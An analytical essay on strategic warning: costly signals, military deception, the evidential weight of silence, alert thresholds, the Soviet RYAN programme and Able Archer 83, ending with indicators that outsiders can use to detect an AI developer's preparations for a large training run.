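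## Costly steps, deception and silence

Analysts can also misjudge an adversary because it has tampered with the evidence. A government may stage preparations for a war it does not intend to fight in order to win concessions, or hide or explain away real preparations in order to achieve surprise. A bluffing government would rather not pay for expensive steps, so checking whether it has taken them can help expose the bluff. Analysts can also look for steps that any attack requires, since a government planning to attack has to take them and can only try to disguise them.

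An actor with no plan is less likely to take a step if it is expensive, and an actor with a plan is more likely to take a step if the plan requires it. Both expense and necessity therefore raise the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule.

### Signals and indices

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action, such as a diplomatic note, that gets its meaning from a shared understanding. A government can send one whether or not it is sincere. An index is behaviour that seems to reveal what an actor can or will do, whatever the actor would like others to think. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes indices as too costly, or too much a part of the actor's basic make-up, to fake.

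China's message to the Indian ambassador in 1950 was a signal, while the late freight trains were an index because, as far as anyone knows, nobody in Beijing arranged the delays to influence the Americans.

Snyder treats signals and indices as early names for what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, because an index does not have to be costly. For example, a soldier who tells his family not to expect him home before winter may reveal a plan at no cost to his government.

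Observers also disagree about what counts as an index. In Yarhi-Milo's example of domestic unrest, an analyst who believes that leaders start wars to distract their people will see riots as a sign of coming aggression, while an analyst who rejects that theory will not. The riots are genuine either way, but their value as evidence depends on whether the theory is true. Once an adversary learns which indices its observers trust, it has a reason to manipulate those indices.

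### Sunk costs and tied hands

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, and they can't recover the money whether or not they fight. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down. A president who promises on television to defend an ally spends nothing at the time, but voters may punish him if he breaks the promise.

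Most real actions fit more than one of these descriptions. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek points out that mobilising troops costs money, may embarrass leaders who then back down, and makes victory more likely. A government with a better chance of winning has more reason to fight, so preparations can strengthen the intention that analysts are trying to infer from them.

Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs that an actor pays now but can offset later by carrying out its threat. Blood supplies near a front seem to be a reducible cost, since refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks and an army that was bluffing will have to throw away what it would have used in a fight.

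In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a threat more believable only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, so they cannot show how often governments that send such signals go on to act.

### Ranking military steps

Grabo contrasts cheap steps, such as a propaganda campaign, an alert or the deployment of several regiments, with expensive ones that take resources away from civilians. The table extends her examples into a rough ranking, though the order could change for a particular country.

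| Step | Cost of taking it | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Public threat | Almost nothing | Low, unless leaders would lose face |
| Alert of units in their barracks | Low | Low |
| Sending several regiments to the border | Moderate | Low; the regiments go home |
| Moving major formations hundreds of kilometres | High | Moderate; the return takes weeks and needs transport again |
| Requisitioning lorries and stocking fuel and ammunition near the front | High; farms and factories lose transport | Moderate; the army has to return the lorries and remove the supplies |
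| Calling up half a million reservists for extended duty | Very high; the economy loses their work | High; the state can send them home but cannot recover the lost work |

An expensive step can be easier to reverse than a cheap one. A threat is the cheapest step on the list, but a leader who has repeated it often enough in public may find taking it back harder than withdrawing a few regiments.

Grabo thinks governments rarely take the expensive steps just for show, but she warns that the steps may be defensive. They are therefore better evidence of how seriously a government takes a dispute than of who will attack.

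### Why a bluffer may still pay

In simple formal models of sunk costs and tied hands, leaders never bluff. In practice, a government with no intention of fighting may still pay for a costly step if it expects to gain more from the other side's concessions. Leaving aside the risk of an accidental war, the bluff is worthwhile when:

cost of the step < chance that the other side gives way × value of the concession

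Suppose an actor that does not intend to fight can mobilise for $1 billion, with a 40 per cent chance of winning a concession worth $10 billion. The expected gain is $4 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the bluff is worthwhile. Analysts therefore need to compare the cost of a step with what the actor could win by it and what the actor can afford. If everyone believes that mobilisation proves an intention to fight, the other side is more likely to give way, which makes bluffing more tempting.

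A costly step may also be taken for one purpose and later serve another. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia. In November, President George H. W. Bush announced large reinforcements so that the force could also attack, and in January 1991 the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An Iraqi analyst who had correctly judged the first deployment to be defensive would have had to revise that judgement, even though many of the same troops were still there.

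### Deception and its usual targets

Much of what Grabo writes about deception comes from Barton Whaley, an American scholar who compiled cases of surprise and deception in war. In Whaley's cases of surprise, victims were most often wrong about the place of the attack (72 per cent of cases), followed by its time (66 per cent) and strength (57 per cent). In 25 per cent, the attack took an unexpected form, such as the use of a new weapon. Many victims made several of these mistakes. A deceiver can also mislead its victim about whether an attack is coming at all, which is the central question for strategic warning.

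Whaley found that a few simple tricks work repeatedly, even against people who use the same tricks. His evidence probably overstates how well deception works, because an army that realises its deception has failed may call off the attack and leave historians little to study.

Even a genuine stolen order can mislead. On 5 November 1941, the Japanese navy issued a war plan with accurate details of its attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia. The plan left out the attack on Pearl Harbor, which commanders communicated only by word of mouth. A spy who stole the document would have had direct evidence of the decision to go to war, but would not have learned that Pearl Harbor was a target.

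### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In 1968 Alexander Dubček's communist government in Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and began political reforms that alarmed Moscow. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies then held three exercises that masked a military build-up. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* lists a command and communications exercise inside Czechoslovakia from 20 to 30 June, a supply exercise from 23 July to 10 August, and an air-defence exercise from 11 to 20 August. The invasion began on the night of 20 August.

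The June exercise gave foreign troops a reason to enter Czechoslovakia. The CIA (1968) had reported that Soviet signal units would take part there, but that no Soviet combat troops or Polish forces would cross the border. Polish troops did take part inside the country. The Czechoslovak Defence Ministry tried, in vague statements, to calm fears that the exercise was cover for an intervention. FBIS (1968), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted in July that the exercises had covered more territory and involved more countries than Moscow had first announced. Moscow also avoided saying clearly when its troops would leave.

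An exercise that grows and runs past its planned end deserves more suspicion than one that keeps to its schedule. But the Soviet Union could have been using its troops in Czechoslovakia to frighten Dubček, and by the end of July it had withdrawn most of them. They stopped just outside the border, though, and the road signs for military convoys into the country stayed up.

The exercises made troop movements a poor guide to Soviet intentions, because each movement now had an official explanation. The Soviet Union also called its July supply preparations an exercise, but they involved larger stocks and more disruption than a drill needed. It recalled reservists and took lorries and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest. The lorries carried supplies to forward bases, and the army kept them until the autumn. CIA analysts considered this the most ominous of the three exercises,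 although most of the American intelligence community still expected Soviet restraint.

These supplies were reliable evidence that Moscow was preparing to invade and of how much it was willing to sacrifice, but they could not show that it had made a final decision. According to the CIA's history, Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until 18 August, and they met Czechoslovak leaders at the start of that month to seek a political settlement. They may have been stocking up for an invasion that they still hoped to avoid. Grabo therefore goes a little too far in saying that there was no conceivable need for the supplies except an actual invasion.

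The talks produced an agreement, and American assessments began to emphasize the danger less. But the Soviet forces had not dispersed, and their supplies were still growing. Anyone who followed only the politics would have thought the threat was receding during the two weeks when the army was finishing its preparations.

### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941

Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939, but by June 1941 it had massed about three million soldiers near the Soviet border. It could not hide so many troops, so it gave false reasons for them. One story was that they were training there, out of reach of British bombers, to invade Britain. Another was that Hitler wanted Soviet concessions and would present an ultimatum before he did anything else.

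Whaley argues in *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), his history of the deception, that the expected ultimatum was the most damaging of these stories. It allowed Stalin to accept that the build-up was real and still believe he had time. Grabo cites this as an example of a common trick in which an attacker makes a firm decision look like a bluff. Wohlstetter had explained Pearl Harbor by the difficulty of telling signals from noise. Whaley thought Stalin's problem was different, because the Germans had given him a clear but false explanation. He wrote elsewhere that such deception aims to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive and wrong".

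The deception made the troops at the border weak evidence of what Germany intended. Their numbers and positions were still reliable evidence of what Germany could do, but Stalin feared that visible preparations against an attack would provoke a war.

Soviet officials could also check the ultimatum story, because a government that wants concessions has to say at some point what it wants. On 14 June, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Germany had made no demands and called rumours of an attack groundless. This gave Berlin an easy opportunity to open negotiations, but it did not respond. Each week of build-up without demands made it less likely that Germany was seeking a bargain. This evidence was far from conclusive, since Hitler could have been saving his demands for the last moment, as would be expected if the story were true. Germany attacked on 22 June without an ultimatum.

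### The decoy flight of June 2025

In June 2025, Israel was bombing Iran, and the United States was considering whether to join. Only the American B-2 bomber could deliver the 30,000-pound bombs designed for deeply buried targets such as Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. On 19 June, the White House said that President Donald Trump would decide within two weeks.

On 21 June, amateur flight trackers and news organisations reported that B-2s had left Missouri and were flying west over the Pacific, apparently towards Guam. They could follow the flight through its refuelling aircraft and radio calls. The United States seemed to be moving bombers closer to Iran, which suggested that an attack might still be days away. Seven other B-2s had flown east with little radio communication. They bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz early on 22 June Iranian time. General Dan Caine,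 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the westward flight was a decoy that very few people had known about.

Grabo advises analysts facing deception to watch the hardware, since an attacker must eventually use its forces. The westward flight complicates this rule because the decoys were real bombers from the same base as the strike force. They gave a false impression of the timing and direction of a possible attack, but they did not make the United States look peaceful. Talk of a decision within two weeks may also have misled Iran about the timing, although Trump could have decided early.

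The tankers were better evidence, because long-range strikes on Iran would need refuelling support. About 30 American refuelling aircraft had crossed the Atlantic to Europe in mid-June. They could also have had other purposes, such as protecting American forces in the region, so their movement showed preparation but did not prove a decision to strike.

Iran does not seem to have been complacent. Satellite images from 19 and 20 June showed lorries and earth-moving equipment at Fordow, and workers had blocked its tunnel entrances with soil before the bombs fell. It is unclear how much the decoys contributed to the surprise, because the B-2 is hard for radar to detect and Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

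Israel's deception of Egypt in 1967 took less effort, and it shows how Grabo's advice can work. On the weekend before it attacked, Israel sent several thousand soldiers on leave, and its defence minister said that it would rely on diplomacy for the present. Neither step was strong evidence of peaceful intent while the rest of the army stayed mobilised. American intelligence had concluded before June that Israel was ready to launch a successful attack with little or no warning. However, the deception was not aimed at the Americans, who could also judge Israel's forces better than the Egyptians could.

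### Domes in the desert

An attempt to hide something can also draw attention to it. Matt Korda's *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) describes how researchers found China's new missile silos in 2021. His colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, Hans Kristensen, started with a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise. He matched its landscape to commercial satellite images and found a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter stood over silos under construction.

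The domes protected the silos from desert weather and hid the inside from satellites, but they were also easy to recognise. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had used them to find three more fields across northern China, with room for 320 silos. That was more than double the number of Russia's operational silos. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the discoveries.

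The disguise failed because it was distinctive. Few other construction projects would put rows of identical domes in a remote desert, so the domes had a high likelihood ratio as evidence of silos. China could have lowered that ratio by covering ordinary building sites in the same way, though at some expense. The tanker trucks in Iraq were much weaker evidence because they had other uses at depots.

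Korda says that the silos indicated an exponential increase in China's nuclear arsenal. The domes showed where China was building silos, but estimating the number of missiles required other evidence, because China could leave some silos empty to make an enemy waste warheads on them.

### How much silence should count

Before Kristensen's discovery, a researcher could have looked at the same deserts, recognised nothing, and concluded that China was building no silos there. Whether that conclusion was reasonable depends on how likely the researcher was to notice the silos if they existed. Seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence:

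likelihood ratio of silence = chance of seeing nothing if the programme exists ÷ chance of seeing nothing if it does not

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. Assume observers would notice an existing programme 80 per cent of the time and never report one that does not exist. If they see nothing, the odds that the programme exists fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1, a probability of about 17 per cent. If they would notice a programme only 20 per cent of the time, the odds fall to 0.8:1, a probability of about 44 per cent.

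| Chance of noticing the programme if it exists | Starting from 50%, seeing nothing leaves | Starting from 90%, seeing nothing leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

Repeating a weak search does not make it strong if the same obstacle can defeat every attempt. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent belief that a programme exists, and satellites would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting it each month. If the months are independent, a year without a detection lowers the belief to about 6 per cent. But if half of all such programmes are underground, where the satellites can never see them, and the monthly chance applies only to the rest, a year without a detection lowers the belief only to about 35 per cent. No further searching with the same satellites can bring it below 33 per cent. To learn more, the analyst needs a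 different kind of search, such as one that tracks purchases or staff.

Analysts can easily overestimate their chance of noticing something. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin almost in front of Western patrols. Grabo says that American intelligence then considered its sources in East Berlin better than those anywhere else in the communist world, and expected a leak to reveal the communists' plans. No leak came. With the figures in the table, analysts who thought they had an 80 per cent chance of hearing about such a plan, when their true chance was 20 per cent, would put its probability at 17 per cent after hearing nothing, when they should put it at 44 per cent.

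In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops and whole missile units to Cuba without a rumour of their departure reaching the West. The United States noticed the build-up only because the Soviet Union had to send the troops and missiles by sea to an island that Americans were watching. The lack of rumours from inside the Soviet Union was therefore almost no evidence against a build-up, but a lack of unusual shipping would have been good evidence against one.

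Grabo points out that an analyst who reported every day that everything was normal would be right about 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody had collected any information. Readers can learn something from a report of no unusual activity only if they know where observers looked and what they could have seen.

Observers can also improve their chances by learning what to look for. After the domes were discovered, researchers could search old and new satellite images for the same shape. Finding no domes in a desert then became better evidence that it had no silos of that kind, as long as China kept hiding them the same way.

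### When silence is the warning

Silence can be evidence of a plan. When Soviet leaders decided on 18 August 1968 to invade Czechoslovakia, American listening posts detected that Soviet military communications had gone quiet across Central Europe, according to the CIA. Armies normally communicate by radio every day, so a sudden stop is unusual. An army that expects to be overheard can avoid giving this warning by keeping up normal radio traffic from its barracks while its troops move out without using their radios.

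The physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar inference in 1942. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and had published a note on it in an American journal. In early 1942 Flyorov, then a Soviet air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign scientists had responded.

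Flyorov found no response. Papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that could release enough energy for a bomb, had disappeared from the American journals. The field's leading researchers had stopped publishing too. He concluded that their work had become secret because the United States was trying to build an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

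The lack of new papers on fission was good evidence because scientists had published about a hundred in 1939, the first year after its discovery. A gap after that was unlikely to be chance. It would have meant little if few people had ever studied the subject.

The war could also explain the missing papers. Physicists across the United States had moved to military work such as radar, and wartime transport problems could have kept journals from reaching Voronezh. If a secret bomb project would produce such a gap 90 per cent of the time and ordinary war work 30 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 3, which would raise a 50 per cent belief to 75 per cent. But if physicists in other branches were still publishing, ordinary war work would be less likely to produce the gap. If that probability were only 5 per cent, the ratio would be 18 and the same 50 per cent belief would rise to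 about 95 per cent.

Flyorov was right about the American project in 1942, but American physicists had begun withholding fission papers before there was a large project to hide. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, they arranged to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. The government was then spending very little on uranium research, so a reader who noticed the gap that autumn and inferred a huge weapons programme would have been wrong. The silence showed that scientists thought fission might be useful for a weapon, but it was weaker evidence than it seems of progress towards building one. The same distinction matters when AI laboratories stop publishing.

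Flyorov's letter probably did less to persuade the Soviet government than the story suggests. Soviet spies had already told Moscow in the autumn of 1941 that Britain was working on a bomb, and their reports were much more specific than an absence of published papers on fission. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed. The American physicists could have made their silence harder to notice by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission, just as an army can keep sending radio messages from a barracks its troops have left.

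## When to act without confirmation

When the Soviet government resumed uranium research in 1942, it did not know whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. The early work was cheap, and facing a rival with such a weapon could have been disastrous, so the research made sense even if a bomb seemed unlikely. A government deciding whether to act on a warning needs to estimate how likely the suspected plan is, and also to weigh the downsides of acting against the harm it could prevent.

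### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose a surprise attack would do 20 units of damage that an alert would prevent, and the alert costs 1. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is the probability of attack times 20. If it goes on alert, it pays 1 whether or not an attack was coming. The alert is therefore worthwhile when:

probability of attack × loss averted > cost of the precaution

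Acting is justified when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avert. Here that threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. A pre-emptive strike might prevent the same damage, but it could also start a war that nobody was planning. If this risk brings the cost of the strike to 15, the strike is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 75 per cent.

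The same evidence can therefore justify an alert but not an attack. In the earlier example of massed troops and field hospitals, two analysts with different starting points ended with estimates of 16 and 68 per cent. The table shows which steps each would find worthwhile, assuming that every step averts the full loss of 20.

| Step | Cost | Worthwhile above | Analyst at 16% | Analyst at 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
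| Alert | 1 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Partial mobilisation | 5 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Pre-emptive strike | 15 | 75% | No | No |

Their disagreement matters only if the government is considering mobilisation. Likewise, more evidence helps the decision only if it could move the probability across a threshold for action.

A step can pass this test and still be a bad choice if a cheaper one works as well. At 80 per cent, the strike and the alert each save an expected 16, but the strike costs 15 and the alert costs 1. The strike is the better choice only if the alert would fail to prevent most of the damage. If the alert averted only 4 of the 20, for example, the strike would be better above 87.5 per cent. The same comparison applies to other drastic steps, such as sabotaging a rival's AI project.

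No government can measure these quantities exactly, but a rough ratio is often enough for precautions with few drawbacks. High thresholds require much better estimates. In the CIA's 1969 trial, the analysts' starting probabilities for a Soviet attack on China ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. If the threshold for a strike had been 75 per cent, the decision would have depended on which analyst was consulted.

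### False alarms and misses

A government that follows the rule will have many false alarms, which are warnings of actions that nobody was planning. If it goes on alert every time the probability is 6 per cent, about 94 alerts in 100 will be unnecessary, but the other six will prevent 120 units of damage, and all 100 alerts together will cost 100 units. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses (planned actions that drew no warning), and only better evidence can reduce both.

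The rule treats each alert as a separate event, so it leaves out some of the harm alerts can do. People stop responding to alarms that keep proving false. If half the forces ignore the next alert, it may avert only 10 units of damage instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 5 to 10 per cent. An adversary can encourage this complacency by staging harmless build-ups, as Egypt did with its yearly exercises before 1973. Alarm can also damage the economy, which was one reason Ukraine was reluctant to mobilise in early 2022.

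Warnings that deter attacks make false alarms seem more common than they are. Suppose a government goes on alert 100 times, and its adversary is planning an attack in 20 of those cases but calls off 15 after seeing the alert, so only five attacks follow. A critic who counts attacks will conclude that 95 alarms were false, when the true number was 80. The critic will also put the probability of attack at 5 per cent, a level that barely justifies an alert, and may recommend ending a policy that prevented 15 attacks.

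Officials can mislead by claiming that every quiet month proves their warnings worked. Checking the claim requires evidence of what the adversary had planned, which may stay secret for decades. It is still unclear, for example, whether President Biden's call to Putin in April 2021 averted an attack on Ukraine.

The other side may also read a precaution as preparation for an attack. If an alert has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a war with a loss of 100, the alert's expected loss doubles from 1 to 2, and the probability of attack needed to justify it doubles to 10 per cent. The danger is greatest when the alert includes steps on the other side's list of warning signs.

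### The Soviet watch for a nuclear attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to watch for it together, in a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, by the CIA historian Ben Fischer (1997), suggests that the programme was partly a response to American naval and air operations close to Soviet borders, which had exposed gaps in Soviet early warning. Memories of the German attack in 1941 also influenced it.

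On 17 February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station a permanent order to look for signs that the United States had decided to use nuclear weapons or was making immediate preparations to do so. Headquarters assumed that even a secret decision would require consultations and practical steps that officers could detect. The officers were to watch government and military sites, recruit service and technical staff there, follow consultations between NATO members, and look for changes in communications.

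Headquarters linked the urgency to the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany. It calculated that they could reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes, whereas missiles launched from the United States would leave about 20 minutes to react. Fischer infers that the Soviet military meant to destroy the Pershings first if RYAN warned of an attack, since waiting for them to be launched would have made little sense. A false alarm could then have led to a Soviet strike, which would have done far more harm than an unnecessary alert.

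The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs that officers were to count, such as unusually full car parks at the White House and government offices, officials leaving receptions at the same time, and former presidents arriving in Washington. It also lists blood drives, museums closing under the pretext of repairs, and the mass slaughter of livestock. This version was written after the 1983 exercise, when the Soviet bloc's services were still arguing about what to include. They agreed on a final list of 292 items in 1986.

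Most of these signs have ordinary causes. If each of 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any month for a harmless reason, officers would see about 15 a month on average in peacetime. A count of full car parks or officials working late therefore means little without a record of what is normal. The compilers partly recognised this, counting only more cars than usual and excluding some kinds of staff activity if a large exercise explained them.

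The order also affected what officers reported. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* argues that Andropov had asked for confirmation of something he already believed, and his officers supplied it. If officers would send an alarming report whether or not they thought an attack was coming, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Similar reports from several capitals would seem to confirm each other, even though they were all answers to the same set of questions.

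It is unclear how much attention Soviet leaders paid to the results. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who said that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the work was a waste of time but set up a round-the-clock centre for it because he had orders to.

Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes RYAN as mainly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German officials that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. This is good evidence that there was no trusted computer system to sound an alarm, but officers had been sending reports for months, and those could have frightened leaders without a computer.

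### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. It ended a larger series of manoeuvres in which 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the exercise used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated each stage of alert up to the highest. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

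An observer looking for preparations for a nuclear attack would have found many of them in this exercise. Soviet planners also had reason to suspect that an exercise might be cover for an attack, because they had used exercises that way against Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Soviet forces reacted by flying more than 36 intelligence missions and moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet military suspended all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some accounts say that Able Archer began on 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects that date on the basis of a US Air Force report written at the time. The suspension therefore began before the exercise, although the larger manoeuvres were already under way.

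Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw that Soviet forces had become more alert and decided not to raise the American alert level. In 1989, shortly before retiring, he complained that the intelligence agencies had never properly examined the danger. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, then reviewed the evidence. Its staff studied hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

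The board concluded in February 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It said the commanders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but found the depth of that concern hard to judge. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had acted on instinct without guidance about Soviet fears.

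The military reaction is weaker evidence of fear than it first appears, because Soviet commanders could have taken these precautions while thinking an attack very unlikely. If going on alert would prevent 1,000 times as much harm in a surprise nuclear attack as the alert itself causes, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is above 0.1 per cent. The same steps would also have been useful for launching a first strike, so an American officer had to consider more than one explanation for them.

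Miles argues that Soviet leaders never feared an attack during Able Archer or considered striking first. He cites East German and Czechoslovak archives showing that the Warsaw Pact's services knew the exercise's scenario in advance and recognised it as a rehearsal. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were also monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release the weapons.

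The Politburo's behaviour supports his argument. It had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, later said that the exercise had never come to its attention. In September, a Soviet satellite system had reported an American missile attack, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Commanders who expected a surprise attack would probably have been harder to convince.

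Miles also says that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who thought the exercise was hiding an attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert then. However, the board's evidence that flights remained suspended until 10 November suggests that not all the precautions ended together.

The claim that the Soviets nearly panicked depends heavily on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November. Researchers have not found the telegram, but that doesn't disprove his account, because most KGB archives are still closed and former Soviet officials may have had reasons to play down their fears. However, the board relied on Western records and interviews, which were much better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of what their leaders believed. On the available evidence, Miles's argument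 that war was not close is stronger.

The board's criticism of how American analysts had reached their conclusions was better founded. The official estimate of May 1984 said that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Its drafters acknowledged that nobody had made a detailed side-by-side comparison of Soviet and American military activities. Without one, they could not tell which Soviet moves were responses to American ones. The board also warned against assuming that Soviet leaders shared Americans' knowledge that the United States would not start a war.

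As a precaution, American officials had kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. This made the exercise look less like a real crisis, in which those leaders would have been involved, and barely affected NATO's training.

### Can governments avoid surprise?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, and most reforms that prevent one kind of error encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and officials begin to ignore their warnings. If they always assume the worst, their governments waste money and may provoke the adversary. Encouraging dissent gives leaders more views to choose from, which makes it easier for them to choose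 the one they already prefer.

Betts also thought that the leaders who use intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect it, so better collection would not be enough. He considered modest improvements worthwhile but concluded that governments also need to tolerate some disasters, because no system can eliminate them.

Erik Dahl, an American scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that researchers had concentrated too much on failures. Studying failures alone cannot show what was different when a warning worked, so Dahl compared them with successes. His cases included Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, as well as terrorist attacks that succeeded and plots that the authorities foiled.

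He found that general warnings were common before both successes and failures. The successes depended on precise intelligence about a particular attack and on leaders willing to listen to it. Before Midway, American code-breakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for the island. They had its garrison report by unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water, and the Japanese soon radioed that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the code-breakers and had his aircraft carriers waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived.

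Dahl's comparison shows that surprise is often avoidable, which is consistent with Betts's limited claim that some failures would always occur. In the successes Dahl studied, the precise intelligence was often direct evidence, such as intercepted plans or an informant inside a terrorist group. A government that has only reports of troop movements and supplies cannot follow Dahl's advice unless it finds a better source. Some foiled plots might also have collapsed without intervention, so counting them as successes may overstate what the intelligence achieved.

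More warning time does not always help. Cozad (2018), in *Strategic Warning on NATO's Eastern Flank*, examined six Soviet and Russian cases from the previous 50 years and found that in many of them it was unclear whether earlier warning would have given policymakers better options. Even an accurate warning prevents little loss if the government has no useful response.

### Readying forces in the western Pacific

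The United States paid less attention to this kind of warning after the Soviet Union collapsed, partly because the forces it already had in a region could deal with most of the likely crises. China's military growth has made that harder in the western Pacific. The American and allied forces normally on duty there may be too few to respond effectively to a Chinese attack. To make more forces available, commanders would have to cut back routine activities, finish maintenance and direct supplies towards combat readiness.

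Getting ships ready takes time, so waiting for near-certainty could leave some in the repair yard when an attack begins. But responding to too many alarms may also leave the fleet less ready, because ships and crews put off routine maintenance and training each time. China could exploit this by staging repeated exercises that look like preparations for war.

Copple describes an American planning meeting at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple recommends plans that commanders can carry out on ambiguous warning. Such a plan works best in stages, each with its own threshold. Speeding up repairs costs little and is worthwhile even when the probability of a threat is low, while sending the whole fleet to sea should require much stronger evidence.

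Another option is to keep more forces in place permanently, so that a successful defence depends less on warning. Cozad recommends this for the Baltic region, where Russia already has an overwhelming local advantage. The government then has to pay for the extra forces even in years when nobody is planning an attack, and the other side may see the larger force as a threat.

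## What outsiders can see of an AI developer's preparations

An AI developer that wants to train a much larger model also has to put equipment in place long before it can use it. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips or more together for weeks or months. The chips need a data centre, one or more buildings that supply them with electricity and remove their heat. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these sites, the data centre with the largest power capacity is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts (MW), about enough to power San Diego.

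A project of that size is hard to hide. Outsiders can follow its construction and estimate how much computing power it will have, although they cannot see the chips.

### An indicator list for a large training run

An analyst can make an indicator list for a training run, as for an offensive, by working backwards to what it requires. In the example below, the lead time is the usual time between a step's appearance and the start of computing at the site. An innocent explanation is any reason for the step other than a large training run.

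| Requirement | Indicator to watch for | Usual lead time | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | The developer or its landlord borrows billions of dollars | One to three years | The company expects more customers |
| Land | Builders clear a very large plot | One to three and a half years | The owner is building a warehouse or ordinary data centre |
| Permits | The company applies to run generators or gas turbines | One to two years | Any large data centre needs them |
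| Power | A new substation or gas turbines appear | About a year or more | Nearby factories or homes need the electricity |
| Network links | Contractors lay fibre-optic cable between sites | Several months to two years | Cloud customers need faster connections |
| Cooling | Chillers or cooling towers appear beside the halls | Four to eight months | The site will run finished models for users |
| Chips | The developer places a very large order | Three months from sale to use, more if the maker is short of stock | The chips will serve users, or replace old ones |
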